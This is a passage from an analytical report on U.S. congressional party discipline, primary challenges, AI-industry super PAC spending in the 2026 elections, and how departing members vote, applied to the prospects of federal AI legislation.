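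Snyder and Groseclose (2001), in *Estimating Party Influence on Roll Call Voting*, replied that their method places moderates nearly as accurately as extremists. Voting is partly random, so moderates don't all vote alike even on lopsided roll calls. They also counted evenly split votes as lopsided if the measure needed a supermajority to pass, and those votes separate moderates from one another.

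*On Measuring Partisanship in Roll Call Voting* (Cox and Poole, 2002) identified a different fault, in the third step of Snyder and Groseclose's method. The probability that a member votes yes should rise along an S-shaped curve as the member's ideal point moves across the scale, but Snyder and Groseclose fitted a straight line. The line's errors run in opposite directions for the two parties, so party can seem to matter even when it does not. In 500 simulated votes without party pressure, the straight line produced false positives 42 percent of the time, even though every member's true ideal point was known. Cox and Poole instead calculated how far apart the parties should be on each vote, given their members' ideal points, and looked for votes on which the actual gap was surprisingly large or small.

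The methods give very different answers for the same Congress, that of 1977–78:

| Method | Close votes with a party effect |
|---|---|
| Snyder and Groseclose, as Cox and Poole read their graph | 56% |
| McCarty and colleagues, repeating the Snyder–Groseclose method | 32% |
| Cox and Poole | 28% |
| McCarty and colleagues, using all votes to estimate ideal points | 7% |

Part of the spread comes from different thresholds for statistical significance. The first two rows should match but don't, which suggests that the result depends heavily on details such as how many policy dimensions the researcher allows for.

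Krehbiel pointed out in *The Coefficient of Party Influence* (2003) that even an accurate *c* measures only the net effect of both parties' efforts. A large value might mean that majority leaders pressed their own members or that minority leaders pressed theirs. A value of zero might mean that neither party's leaders pressed their members, or that both pressed equally hard and their efforts canceled out. In an appendix, he applied this to gun control, where null results may not mean that leaders left members alone.

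Cox and Poole found evidence of party influence in all but one Congress from 1877 to 1999. The influence was greater on procedural and party-defining votes, as cartel theory predicts. McCarty and colleagues found evidence of party discipline in the ideal points, or estimated ideological positions, of legislators who switch parties. That suggests party affects a member's whole voting record more than particular votes. Members who have decided to leave Congress provide another test of party influence, since party leaders have less to offer them.

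### Evidence from whip counts

Roll calls record votes only after leaders have pressed members for support. Canen and colleagues also used private whip counts from 1977 to 1986, which recorded what House members told their own party's leaders before the vote. The data cover 711 members, 315 whip counts and 5,424 roll calls.

On majority-party bills that had both a whip count and a roll call, leaders increased their support from an average of about 160 members at the count to about 218 at the roll call, the number needed to pass a bill in a full House. Canen and colleagues estimate that party discipline accounted for 34 percent of the gap between the parties' standard left-right scores in 1977–78 and 44 percent in 1985–86. They calculate that without it, some major economic bills of the period would have failed or lost substantial support.

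The 58 votes probably overstate how many minds leaders changed. Canen and colleagues counted members as opposed if they were undecided, gave no answer or expected to be absent, which was about 30 percent of responses. Some of these members would have voted yes anyway. One reason to count them this way is that members who dodge a whip's question are often reluctant to support the party. Leaders also took whip counts on only about 6 percent of bills and dropped about two in seven of those, so the bills that reached a roll call were ones they thought they could win.

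In the model behind these estimates, leaders can win over members who are nearly indifferent to a bill but not those who strongly oppose it. A whip earns a reward, *r*, for each assigned member who votes with the party. Shifting a member's position by an amount *y* takes effort *c(y)*, which rises with *y*, so the whip will push no further than the point where *c(y) = r*. Whips probably could not have changed Josh Hawley's vote on the 2025 moratorium, but a senator who had barely thought about state AI laws was within reach.

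Canen, Kendall and Trebbi attribute about 65 percent of the polarization in 2018 roll calls to party discipline in *Political Parties as Drivers of U.S. Polarization*, a later study covering 1927 to 2018. If they are right, most of the distance between the two parties' voting records reflects pressure rather than belief. Republicans and Democrats may be closer together on an AI bill that leaders leave alone than those records suggest.

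### Party loyalty and the election calendar

House members side with their party less often as an election approaches. Lindstädt and Vander Wielen, in *Dynamic Partisanship*, examined 9,867 votes from 1955 to 2004 in which a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other. The average member's probability of voting with the party fell by about 9 percentage points over the two-year cycle. For the most electorally secure members it fell from 96.5 to 92.4 percent, and for the most vulnerable from 84.9 to 74.3 percent. Much of the drop came in the first year, and the probability fell again just before the election.

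One explanation for lower party loyalty before elections is that voters pay more attention as an election nears and tend to punish members for partisanship. The same members were more loyal to their party between an election and the end of that Congress than in the two months before the election, which suggests that members don't simply compromise more as a Congress ends.

Leaders respond by scheduling fewer divisive votes late in the election cycle. In 2010, Democratic leaders openly postponed a vote on extending the Bush tax cuts until after the midterms to spare their members an unpopular choice. In a 218-member majority, a 9-point fall in loyalty would mean about 20 more defections on a typical party-line vote. A speaker who can lose only two members would have to cancel most such votes or win back nearly all the defectors.

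European parties often suppress dissent on divisive issues at election time, according to Weber and Parsons in *Dynamic party unity*. American candidates depend more on their personal reputations, so they have more reason to distance themselves from their party. However, the House data end in 2004, and a member who worries mainly about a primary may become more loyal as the election approaches.

### AI bills in September 2026

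By September 2026, AI companies themselves had warned Congress about the national security risks of frontier models. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that neither party had agreed on a legislative plan and that some members doubted Congress needed to act at all.

President Trump called the fears a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy," and posted on September 14 that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Speaker Johnson said that Congress would not take the lead and should resist "some sort of emergency moratorium," as Phifer reported in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (2026). He meant a pause in AI development, not the 2025 moratorium on state laws. Two days later, he said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate." On September 29, after a White House meeting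 with AI executives, he promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

Senators and Democratic leaders held a range of positions in mid-September:

| Member | Role | Position |
|---|---|---|
| John Thune | Senate majority leader, Republican | Was writing a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, but unsure it would get any traction |
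| John Barrasso | Senate majority whip, Republican | Saw no proposal close to a vote |
| Ted Cruz | Senate Commerce chair, Republican | Was working toward a committee vote, but unsure of bipartisan agreement |
| Thom Tillis | Retiring Republican senator | Rejected the "hoax" label, but wanted industry to write the rules first |
| Josh Hawley | Republican senator | Wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models |
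| Maria Cantwell | Senior Democrat on Senate Commerce | Opposed light rules, and preemption if the federal standard is weak |
| Hakeem Jeffries | House minority leader, Democrat | Cited Lori Trahan's work as an example of what Democrats were doing |

Senate leaders had not settled on a position on AI regulation, so Republican senators had little to defy. Several said that their weekly policy lunch on September 15 had not covered the subject in depth. When Tillis contradicted Trump that day, he broke no commitment to Senate leaders. He also had less to fear than most because he was leaving the Senate. Hawley, who was not leaving, was promoting a testing bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat.

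But members who are free to back any bill can easily split their support among so many that none passes. Suppose 240 House members want some kind of AI safety law, but 100 prefer one bill, 80 a second and 60 a third. No bill is near 218 votes, so no single member's vote is decisive. A party leader could pick one bill, have the whips count votes, trade favors and win over most of the other members, much as leaders gained 58 votes on the average bill in the whip-count study. In September, no leader was doing that for the FRONTIER Act or its rivals. One rival bill, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would have required a "kill switch" in powerful models and allowed the Department of Homeland Security to order shutdowns.

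Johnson could stop all of these bills by not scheduling them. But Democrats held about 214 House seats, so if they had all agreed on one bill, they would have needed only four Republican signatures on a discharge petition to force a vote. They had not agreed, partly because some disliked the preemption clause in Trahan's bill.

It is hard to tell how much Trump's pressure mattered. Johnson may have opposed legislation because Trump did, or because he already shared Trump's view, which is the problem Krehbiel raised. Thune kept working on a bill after Trump's posts, so the president had not stopped every effort. The midterms, seven weeks away, also discouraged action, and Barrasso cited a lack of time and other priorities. Lindstädt and Vander Wielen would expect leaders to avoid a divisive vote so close to an election, even without pressure from Trump.

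From January 2027, Democratic leaders will decide which AI bills reach the floor in both chambers. Members are usually most loyal to their party at that stage of the election cycle. But Democratic leaders will have much less influence over the Republicans whose votes they would need to override a veto, because those members depend on Republican leaders for committee posts and on Republican voters, many of whom listen to Trump, for renomination.

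## Primary challenges and AI industry money

Few members of Congress lose a primary. About 1 percent of House members seeking reelection lost renomination in 2018, 2 percent in 2020, 4 percent in 2022 and 1 percent in 2024. The 2022 figure is high partly because recent redistricting left several pairs of sitting members running against each other.

### Why a small risk can change a vote

Members still worry about primaries, and even at these odds the worry can be reasonable. Suppose a member likes an AI bill, but voting for it would anger the party's most active voters. If the member values keeping the seat 20 times as much as passing the bill, they would accept up to 5 percentage points of added risk of defeat to cast a vote that was certain to decide the outcome (0.05 × 20 = 1). But a vote is rarely certain to be decisive. In the earlier example of five undecided members, the chance is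 37.5 percent, so an added risk of just under 2 points is enough to make the member vote no.

The low defeat rate also understates the risk of provoking a primary challenge, because most of the members it counts took care to avoid one. Ten House Republicans voted to impeach Trump in January 2021. Four of them retired, and four of the six who ran again lost their primaries. A Republican thinking of crossing Trump would pay more attention to those six than to the overall rate of 1 or 2 percent. But a vote for AI audits would probably anger far fewer people than a vote to impeach a president of one's own party.

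### What researchers have found about primaries

*Rejecting Compromise* (2020), by Sarah Anderson, Daniel Butler and Laurel Harbridge-Yong, examines legislators' fear that primary voters will punish them for compromising. The researchers asked state legislators what gasoline tax they preferred, and then whether they would vote for a bill that moved the tax only part of the way there. Most said they would, but a sizable minority would not, even though the bill was closer to their own preference than existing law. Legislators who expected primary voters to punish them for compromising were more likely to refuse. The researchers also surveyed voters and concluded that the fear has some basis, although the voters who punish compromise are a subset of the primary electorate with rigid views on the issue.

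These are survey answers, and legislators who dislike compromise for other reasons may use primary voters as an excuse. Still, the gasoline tax question resembles the choice that a Republican who wants broader preemption faces on the FRONTIER Act. Anderson and colleagues suggest negotiating such deals in private, roughly as Congress does with the annual defense bill.

*Getting Primaried* (Robert Boatright, 2013) examines primary challenges to House incumbents since 1970. It found that challenges were not unusually common in the 2000s, although commentators had begun to talk as if they were. Members still drew opponents because of scandal, age or redistricting, but more challengers were accusing the incumbent of being too moderate, and national groups and distant donors were funding some of those campaigns. A national group can use a single challenge over one issue to warn other members.

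Shigeo Hirano and James Snyder are less worried about primaries. In *Primary Elections in the United States* (2019), they argue that primaries do the most good in open seats that one party is sure to win in November. The primary is voters' only real chance to choose in these seats, and they tend to nominate the better-qualified candidate. New York's 12th district, where AI groups spent the most in 2026, was such a seat.

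The evidence that primaries drive the parties apart is weak. Hirano, Snyder, Ansolabehere and Hansen (2010) found little sign that the introduction of primaries, primary turnout or the threat of primary competition made roll-call voting in Congress more partisan. McGhee and colleagues (2014) found that rules about who may vote in a primary made little difference to how extreme state legislators were.

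Both sets of findings can be true. If nearly every member fears a primary to a similar degree, comparing members will not detect the fear. The studies also use left-right scores averaged over hundreds of votes, so they could miss a threat that changes three or four votes. Some primary pressure has nothing to do with left and right. Bob Good of Virginia had one of the most conservative records in the House, but he lost the 2024 primary to John McGuire, whom Trump backed after Good endorsed Ron DeSantis over Trump for president. A Republican with a perfect conservative score could be vulnerable over an AI vote if Trump treated it as a test of loyalty.

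### Republican senators who lost renomination in 2026

At least two Republican senators lost renomination in 2026, out of roughly two dozen senators of both parties who sought another term. No elected senator had lost renomination since 2012.

Bill Cassidy of Louisiana voted to convict Trump in the 2021 impeachment trial. In February 2025 Cassidy, a physician, cast a crucial committee vote to advance Robert F. Kennedy Jr. as health secretary, despite public doubts about Kennedy's views on vaccines. Trump endorsed Representative Julia Letlow against him anyway, and Letlow won the nomination. If Cassidy voted for Kennedy to avoid a primary challenge, it did not work. Other Republicans could conclude that they should never cross Trump, or that there is little point in making amends afterward.

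In Texas, Attorney General Ken Paxton, a Trump ally, beat Senator John Cornyn in the Republican runoff, although Senate Republican leaders had supported Cornyn. Paxton then lost the seat to the Democrat James Talarico (White 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*). A party can therefore lose a seat as well as an incumbent through a primary challenge, which is one reason leaders usually defend incumbents. A president with a grievance may weigh that loss differently.

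The threat of a primary challenge can also lead a member to retire. Thom Tillis of North Carolina announced his retirement in June 2025, a day after Trump threatened to support a challenger.

AI played no visible part in these contests. House incumbents also lost, but redistricting explains some of those defeats. After Texas redrew its map in 2025, Representative Julie Johnson, a Democrat, lost a runoff to Colin Allred, a former House member. Al Green lost to Christian Menefee, another sitting Democrat.

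### Who paid for the AI campaigns

Most of the AI money in 2026 went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission, but nonprofits linked to them can often keep their donors secret.

Leading the Future, the largest network, began in August 2025. It supports light regulation and national AI rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million together, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page compiled from federal filings. The network has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican arm, American Mission. A fourth committee, Building the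 Future, appeared in October to support candidates who favor data centers.

The network announced in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The committees reported raising $80.8 million in their filings. Part of the gap may be money held by Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not disclose its donors. The committees spent $37.6 million for or against candidates in 50 federal races, half of it supporting Republicans, and ended the campaign with just over $20 million, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

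Public First formed months later to oppose Leading the Future. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, an Oklahoma Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Utah Republican, lead its Democratic and Republican arms. Its parent nonprofit received $20 million from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the super PACs $1 million. The nonprofit said in June that it had raised $80 million in all, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Citation Needed's *Public First*, a tally from before the November election, shows $23.3 million of spending in 14 races. Public First campaigns for stronger safeguards, though critics say Anthropic is seeking rules that would benefit its own business.

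Meta concentrated on state legislatures. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that the company funds super PACs in Texas and California and shares another with Google. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that one Meta-backed group spent $1.2 million in the Texas state primaries. This strategy suits a company worried about state AI laws, which Congress has not overridden.

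White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $79 million that all the AI groups together had spent on 68 House and Senate seats by November 3. About $50 million helped Democrats and $29 million helped Republicans. Roughly a third of the total went to a single Democratic primary.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly and a former computer engineer, announced in October 2025 that he would run for Congress in New York's 12th district, in Manhattan. The incumbent, Jerry Nadler, was retiring, and the district is so Democratic that the primary would in effect choose his successor. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's frontier safety law. Within weeks, Leading the Future named him as its first target.

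Think Big started with television ads and messages attacking Bores. By February 19 it had spent $1.1 million, and Public First's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Other groups also supported him, including You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* recorded spending as of early June, and the total more than doubled before the vote.

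| Date | AI groups against Bores | AI groups for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| February 19, 2026 | $1.1 million | $450,000 |
| Early June | $4.2 million | $5.5 million |
| Final | $8.2 million | about $19 million |

Public First accounts for $13.2 million of the last figure. Bores warned during the campaign that the spending against him would deter other lawmakers from regulating AI, Newsday reported.

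Bores lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member and Nadler's choice. Lasher led 39 percent to 35 percent with 85 percent of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* quotes Bores as saying in his concession speech that powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example."

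The result is hard to credit to Leading the Future, because Lasher was the favorite and former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to help him (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). Together, Bloomberg's and Leading the Future's money came to about $18 million against Bores, close to the $19 million for him. The attacks also made Bores nationally known and attracted much of the money that supported him, so he might have lost by more without them.

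Leading the Future did not get a friendlier member of Congress either. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. After winning, he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you," and promised to pursue the same regulations as Bores.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly meant as a signal to other politicians. Legislators can expect attacks if they write AI safety bills without the industry's input, and help from Public First if they champion regulation. On that reading, the $8.2 million was partly aimed at politicians who were not running in New York. But those politicians also saw rival groups spend more than twice as much to defend Bores, so the signal was mixed.

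### The win-loss record

Candidates backed by the AI groups won nearly all of their primaries. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won, two had not yet had their primaries, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois, had lost, according to a CNBC report on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and all of them except Bores had won.

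AI groups did much worse in November. White's list of competitive races called by November 4 includes nine in which these groups had spent money in the primary or the general election. The side they supported lost six and won two, and the groups were divided in the ninth.

| Race | What AI groups did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Supported Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Supported Mike Rogers (R) | Lost |
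| Iowa Senate | Supported Ashley Hinson (R) | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Supported Susan Collins (R) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Supported Roger Marshall (R) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Supported Rhett Marques (R) in the primary | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Supported Pete Ricketts (R) in the primary | Won |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First opposed Gabe Evans (R) | Won |
| North Carolina 1st district | One group supported Laurie Buckhout (R) in the primary, another opposed her | Divided |

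Most of these candidates were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans, so their losses are weak evidence that AI money repels voters. The strongest evidence of a backlash comes from South Carolina. Leading the Future's committees spent $5.2 million on Graham, an appointed senator who had said the country needed to build data centers. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline," and an ad told voters that data centers were bankrolling her campaign (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*).

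The high success rate in primaries comes largely from the choice of races. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future copied, boasted of winning about 92 percent of its races in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the clear or likely favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White counted 105 safe contests among the 171 in which crypto and AI groups spent money, and calls spending on them "back the winners." Supporting near-certain winners gives a donor a good record and some goodwill without changing who sits in Congress.

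AI groups avoided close contests in the fall. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked the data center buildout.

AI money may have mattered more in two primaries where Public First helped or hurt a sitting House Democrat. The group spent $1.6 million to support Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who led by only a little more than 1,000 votes on primary night, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). She went on to win. In Texas, it spent about $400,000 to help Allred, who beat the incumbent, Johnson, by 55 to 45 percent, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker.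 Foushee's race was close enough that the $1.6 million could have decided it, but so could many other factors. Neither primary tested what happens to a member who votes for or against an AI bill, because there had been so few such votes.

### Did the money change votes on bills?

A study of whether members of Congress changed their votes after receiving AI money would need votes from before and after the spending, and there are none from after it. Both chambers voted on the moratorium before Leading the Future existed. Negotiators kept preemption out of the December 2025 defense bill without a separate vote on the clause, and the FRONTIER Act did not reach the floor before the 2026 election.

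Even with roll calls, comparing members who received help with those who did not would be misleading. Suppose half the House favors preemption and an industry group supports 40 members, 36 of whom already agree with it. Then 90 percent of those members would vote for preemption, against about half the House overall, even if the money changed nobody's mind. American Mission was supporting Jay Obernolte in late May 2026, days before he released a draft bill with a preemption clause, according to the same tracker. Despite the timing, the money probably followed his views, because he had wanted national AI rules long before Leading the Future existed.

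The groups also favored incumbents and safe seats, so a supported candidate's victory is weak evidence that the money had an effect. Leading the Future gave more support to Republicans, who were already more inclined to favor preemption, so in a simple comparison some of the effect of party would look like an effect of the money. The effects of two networks pressing in opposite directions could also cancel out, the same difficulty Krehbiel raised about party leaders.

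Research on other industries gives a rough idea of what to expect. Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and congressional votes. In about three-quarters of the tests, contributions had no statistically significant effect or appeared to push votes against the donors' interests. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) avoided the selection problem by running an experiment. An advocacy group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with constituents who had donated to campaigns, and randomly varied whether each office was told they were donors. Constituents identified as donors were three to four times as likely to meet the member or a senior aide. The experiment measured access, not votes, and the donors had given directly to campaigns. But access is a plausible way for AI money to matter, since a meeting can shape the text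 of a bill that never gets a recorded vote.

Deterrence is harder still to observe. If the attack on Bores persuaded legislators not to introduce safety bills, there would be no record of the bills they dropped. The available evidence suggests that it did not deter them. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act a month after Leading the Future announced its campaign against Bores, and the FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it a month after he lost. The FRONTIER Act is weaker evidence because it includes the preemption that Leading the Future wants.

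White argues that much of the crypto groups' leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear, and that the November losses have reduced it. The same probably applies to AI groups, which had a shorter track record. The industry lost six of its nine close November races, so members have less reason to fear being its next target. But Leading the Future can still threaten a member in a low-turnout primary, where it needs to sway far fewer voters than in November, and it has $20 million left to start with.

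## How members vote after they decide to leave

A primary challenge or a super PAC has little influence over a member who is not running again. Economists call this the last-term problem. In models dating back to Robert Barro (1973) and John Ferejohn (1986), voters get politicians to do what they want by threatening to replace them, so a politician in a final term should stop worrying about what voters want. Political scientists call the result shirking, whether the member votes against the wishes of voters or party or stops turning up.

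Decades of research suggest that most members who decide to leave will vote much as they did before, so their departure alone may not make most of them more likely to support an unpopular AI compromise.

### What departing members still have to lose

Departing members may have to consider their party and possible future employers as well as voters. How much they do depends on how they leave.

| How the member leaves | Voters | Party leaders | Future employers |
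|---|---|---|---|
| Retires from politics | No further hold | Little hold | Some hold, if the member wants a job in business, lobbying or government |
| Runs for governor or senator | A statewide electorate replaces the old one | Strong hold, because the member needs a nomination and campaign help | Little hold, unless the campaign fails |
| Loses reelection | No further hold | Little hold | Strong hold, if the member needs work soon |

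Federal law bars former House members from lobbying Congress for one year and former senators for two, but they can advise companies or run advocacy groups immediately. Whether the prospect of such work changes votes on AI would be hard to measure, because members rarely disclose job talks before they leave. Most of the research on departing members is about voters and parties instead, and it covers members' attendance and speeches as well as their votes.

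### Do retiring members vote differently?

In 1987, John Lott found no change in the voting of retiring House members. Ten years later, Stephen Bronars and Lott used retirement to test whether campaign donations buy votes. Retiring members no longer need donations, so if the money had been buying their votes, their votes should change when it stops. Their votes did not change, and Bronars and Lott concluded that donors give to politicians who already agree with them. *Out of Office, Out of Step?* (Schönenberger 2024) cites these two studies and several others that found no link between retirement and a change in ideology.

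Studies like these can miss a change if they compare whole Congresses, because many members have not yet decided to leave when a Congress begins. Lawrence Rothenberg and Mitchell Sanders (2000) looked only at the last six months of each Congress, when nearly all members know whether they are running again. They used W-NOMINATE, a method that estimates ideal points from roll calls on a scale from −1 (very liberal) to +1 (very conservative), and measured how far each member's score moved, in either direction, from one of these periods to the next. Departing members' scores moved slightly more than those of members seeking reelection.

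In a 2004 reanalysis, Jamie Carson and three co-authors compared departing members only with colleagues in the same Congress, and the effect disappeared. This can happen because W-NOMINATE estimates each Congress separately, so everyone's scores can drift when the mix of votes changes. For example, suppose everyone's score moves by 0.05 in one Congress, when 40 of 400 members are leaving, and by 0.15 in the next, when 80 of 400 are leaving. Averaged over both Congresses, departing members moved by 0.117 and the others by 0.097. Departing members appear to have changed more only because more of them left in the Congress with the larger drift.

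Rothenberg and Sanders published a reply, but Schönenberger's review, twenty years later, accepts the criticism. Rothenberg and Sanders's measure has another weakness, which is that retiring members miss more votes, so estimates of their positions are noisier. If the direction of change is ignored, this noise looks like a change in position.

Tien (2001), in *Representation, Voluntary Retirement, and Shirking in the Last Term*, handled the drift in ratings differently and reached the opposite conclusion, that members who retired voluntarily did shirk. Many older studies used annual ratings of members from Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group. The group picks different votes every year, so a 75 in one year may not equal a 75 in another. Tien used a version of the ratings that other researchers had adjusted to make them comparable.

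James Snyder and Michael Ting (2003) found that, among retiring House members, only those from closely divided districts took more extreme positions. But Snyder and Ting acknowledged that members may retire because they expect to lose, perhaps after their voting has already started to change.

### Party pressure on procedural votes

Most of this research treats shirking as a break with voters. Jenkins, Crespin and Carson (2003), in *Parties as Procedural Coalitions in Congress*, used departing members to look for pressure from party leaders. They assumed that three things could shape a vote, depending on the member's plans:

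- Members seeking reelection respond to their own views, their party and their voters.
- Members running for higher office respond to their own views and their party.
- Retiring members respond only to their own views.

If that is right, a change in voting among retiring members but not among those running for higher office suggests party influence. Jenkins and colleagues tested this on 3,844 observations of House members from 1975 to 1998, again using the last six months of each Congress. They estimated separate scores for final passage votes and procedural votes, such as motions to end debate.

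"Parties as Procedural Coalitions in Congress" (Jenkins, Crespin and Carson, 2005) found evidence of party influence on procedural votes but not on final passage, almost entirely in the majority party. This fits Cox and McCubbins's account of the majority as a cartel. Voters follow final passage fairly closely, so leaders let members defect when the outcome is safe. Few voters notice procedural votes, and leaders punish defections on them more severely.

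The test depends on how Jenkins and colleagues classified members. They counted members as seeking higher office only if they reached the general election. Robin Kelly and Raja Krishnamoorthi, Illinois Democrats, ran for the Senate and lost the primary on March 17, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Casualty List* (2026), so Jenkins and colleagues would have classified both as retiring. If the theory is right, the party lost its leverage over them when they lost the primary, with more than nine months left in their terms.

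House members who leave to run for higher office still answer to voters. A candidate for governor has to appeal to a whole state, starting with the party's primary voters. Members who leave to run for statewide office change their voting between the first and second years of their last term, partly by moving toward the rest of their party's delegation from the state. The state party may be influencing them, since it can help or hurt their campaigns, or they may be adjusting to a new electorate, but in either case they are not voting purely on their own views.

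The distinction between procedure and final passage matters for AI bills because leaders have mostly stopped them before a final vote. If the pattern from 1975 to 1998 still holds, a retiring member of the majority is more likely to rebel on a special rule than on the bill itself. That member would have been a Republican in 2025 and 2026 and would be a Democrat from January 2027.

### Why the studies disagree

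Researchers can see when a member announces a retirement, but not when the member decided on it. If a senator decides in January to leave, starts voting differently in February and announces in December, a comparison of votes before and after December would miss the change. Relying on announcement dates therefore understates how much members change their voting after they decide to leave.

Many of the members most likely to vote against their districts' wishes also lose an election before they can retire. Suppose 20 of 100 new members have views that fit their districts badly. Each of the 20 has a 30 percent chance of losing any reelection race, and each of the other 80 has a 5 percent chance. After four reelection races, about 5 of the 20 and 65 of the 80 remain, so the badly matched share has fallen to 7 percent. After nine, it is below 2 percent. Most members who last that long and then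 retire can vote as they please without disappointing their voters, because their views match.

If so, the null results may arise because members who last long enough to retire were already voting much as they wanted. The results do not show that elections have no effect on sitting members.

### Members who narrowly lost

Schönenberger avoided both problems by studying House members who lost reelection. These members did not choose to leave, and those who narrowly lost should resemble those who narrowly won. In the weeks after the November election, both groups vote on the same bills, but only the winners still have voters to please. He compared each narrow loser's change in voting after the election with the change among narrow winners from the same party in the same Congress.

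Suppose a Democrat who narrowly lost moves from −0.30 to −0.42, while a Democrat who narrowly won moves from −0.30 to −0.32. The winner's change reflects whatever affected everyone, such as a different set of bills. Subtracting it from the loser's change gives the effect of losing, a move of 0.10 to the left.

The real estimate was also about 0.1, and defeated Democrats became more liberal while defeated Republicans became more conservative. A shift of 0.1 is 5 percent of the full scale, or roughly the average distance between a House member and their party's median in 2019–2020. The effect was larger among members whom Schönenberger's model had predicted to be in tight races, who had the strongest reason to moderate their votes while running.

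He also considered other explanations. Members might have voted out of anger at losing, but anger should be strongest after an unexpected defeat, and the shift was larger among members who could see defeat coming. They might have stopped trading votes with the other party, but active dealmakers changed no more than others. Defeated members also missed 4.5 percentage points more votes, but the shift remained after he accounted for the absences.

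Losing an election did not change how often members voted with their party's whip. This may be compatible with Jenkins and colleagues' finding that party influence weakens when members leave, although the two results seem to conflict. A defeated Republican who becomes more conservative would normally vote with other Republicans more often, but weaker party pressure could offset that increase.

The study found that members from competitive districts who had been moderating their votes to win elections went back to voting like the rest of their party after they decided to leave. For these members, the result contradicts the popular idea that leaving office makes politicians more moderate. It may not apply to a senator who retires from a safe seat, and it fits poorly with research on term-limited state legislators, which found no shift on the left-right scale.

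### Missing votes and speaking freely

Researchers agree more about attendance. Departing members miss more votes, which could matter as much as a change of mind in a closely divided House. By May 2026, 36 House Republicans and 20 Democrats had announced that they were leaving. If each had missed an additional 4.5 percentage points of votes, about 1.6 more Republicans and 0.9 more Democrats would have been absent per roll call, on average, and the Republican margin would have shrunk by less than one vote. The budget package with the moratorium passed the House by one vote in May 2025.

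Retirement also changes how members speak. Romano (2017), in *When members of Congress announce their retirement, this is how they change*, compared the floor speeches of 103 House members before and after they announced their retirements between 1997 and 2007. He looked for signs of what psychologists call complex thinking, such as accepting several points of view rather than speaking with certainty. Members' speeches showed more complex thinking after the announcement, and the most ideological members changed the most. The effect was strongest in the first few months and then faded. By the end of their terms, many were giving nostalgic speeches and thanking supporters.

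After Republican senators Bob Corker and Jeff Flake denounced President Trump and announced that they would not run in 2018, Romano predicted that their votes would change much less than their language. Reporters likewise risk reading too much into a retiring member's blunt remarks about the dangers of AI, which make news but are weak evidence of how that member will vote.

### Departures from the 2025–2026 Congress

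The number of House members choosing to leave was the highest in more than three decades, according to Brookings' *House retirement wave signals deep institutional frustration* (2026). The Republicans among them included three committee chairs and 18 subcommittee chairs. Later counts are in Roll Call's *‘Screw this, I’m out’*, Ballotpedia's *Sixty-nine members of the U.S. Congress have announced they will not seek* and NPR's *A record number of congressional lawmakers aren't running for reelection in 2026* (2025), which NPR updated until June 2026.

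| Count | House members leaving | Senators leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings, April 2026 | 56, including 35 Republicans | not counted |
| Roll Call, May 2026 | 56, including 36 Republicans | 11, including 7 Republicans |
| Ballotpedia, June 2026 | 58, including 36 Republicans | 11 |
| NPR, June 2026 | 58 | 14 |

NPR's Senate figure is higher at least partly because it includes senators whose seats were not up in 2026. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Michael Bennet of Colorado ran for governor and would give up their seats only if they won, according to OPB's *More than 10% of Congress won’t return to their seats after 2026* (2025). NPR separately counted five members who had died, ten who had resigned and six who had lost primaries. All these counts predate the November election, when more incumbents lost.

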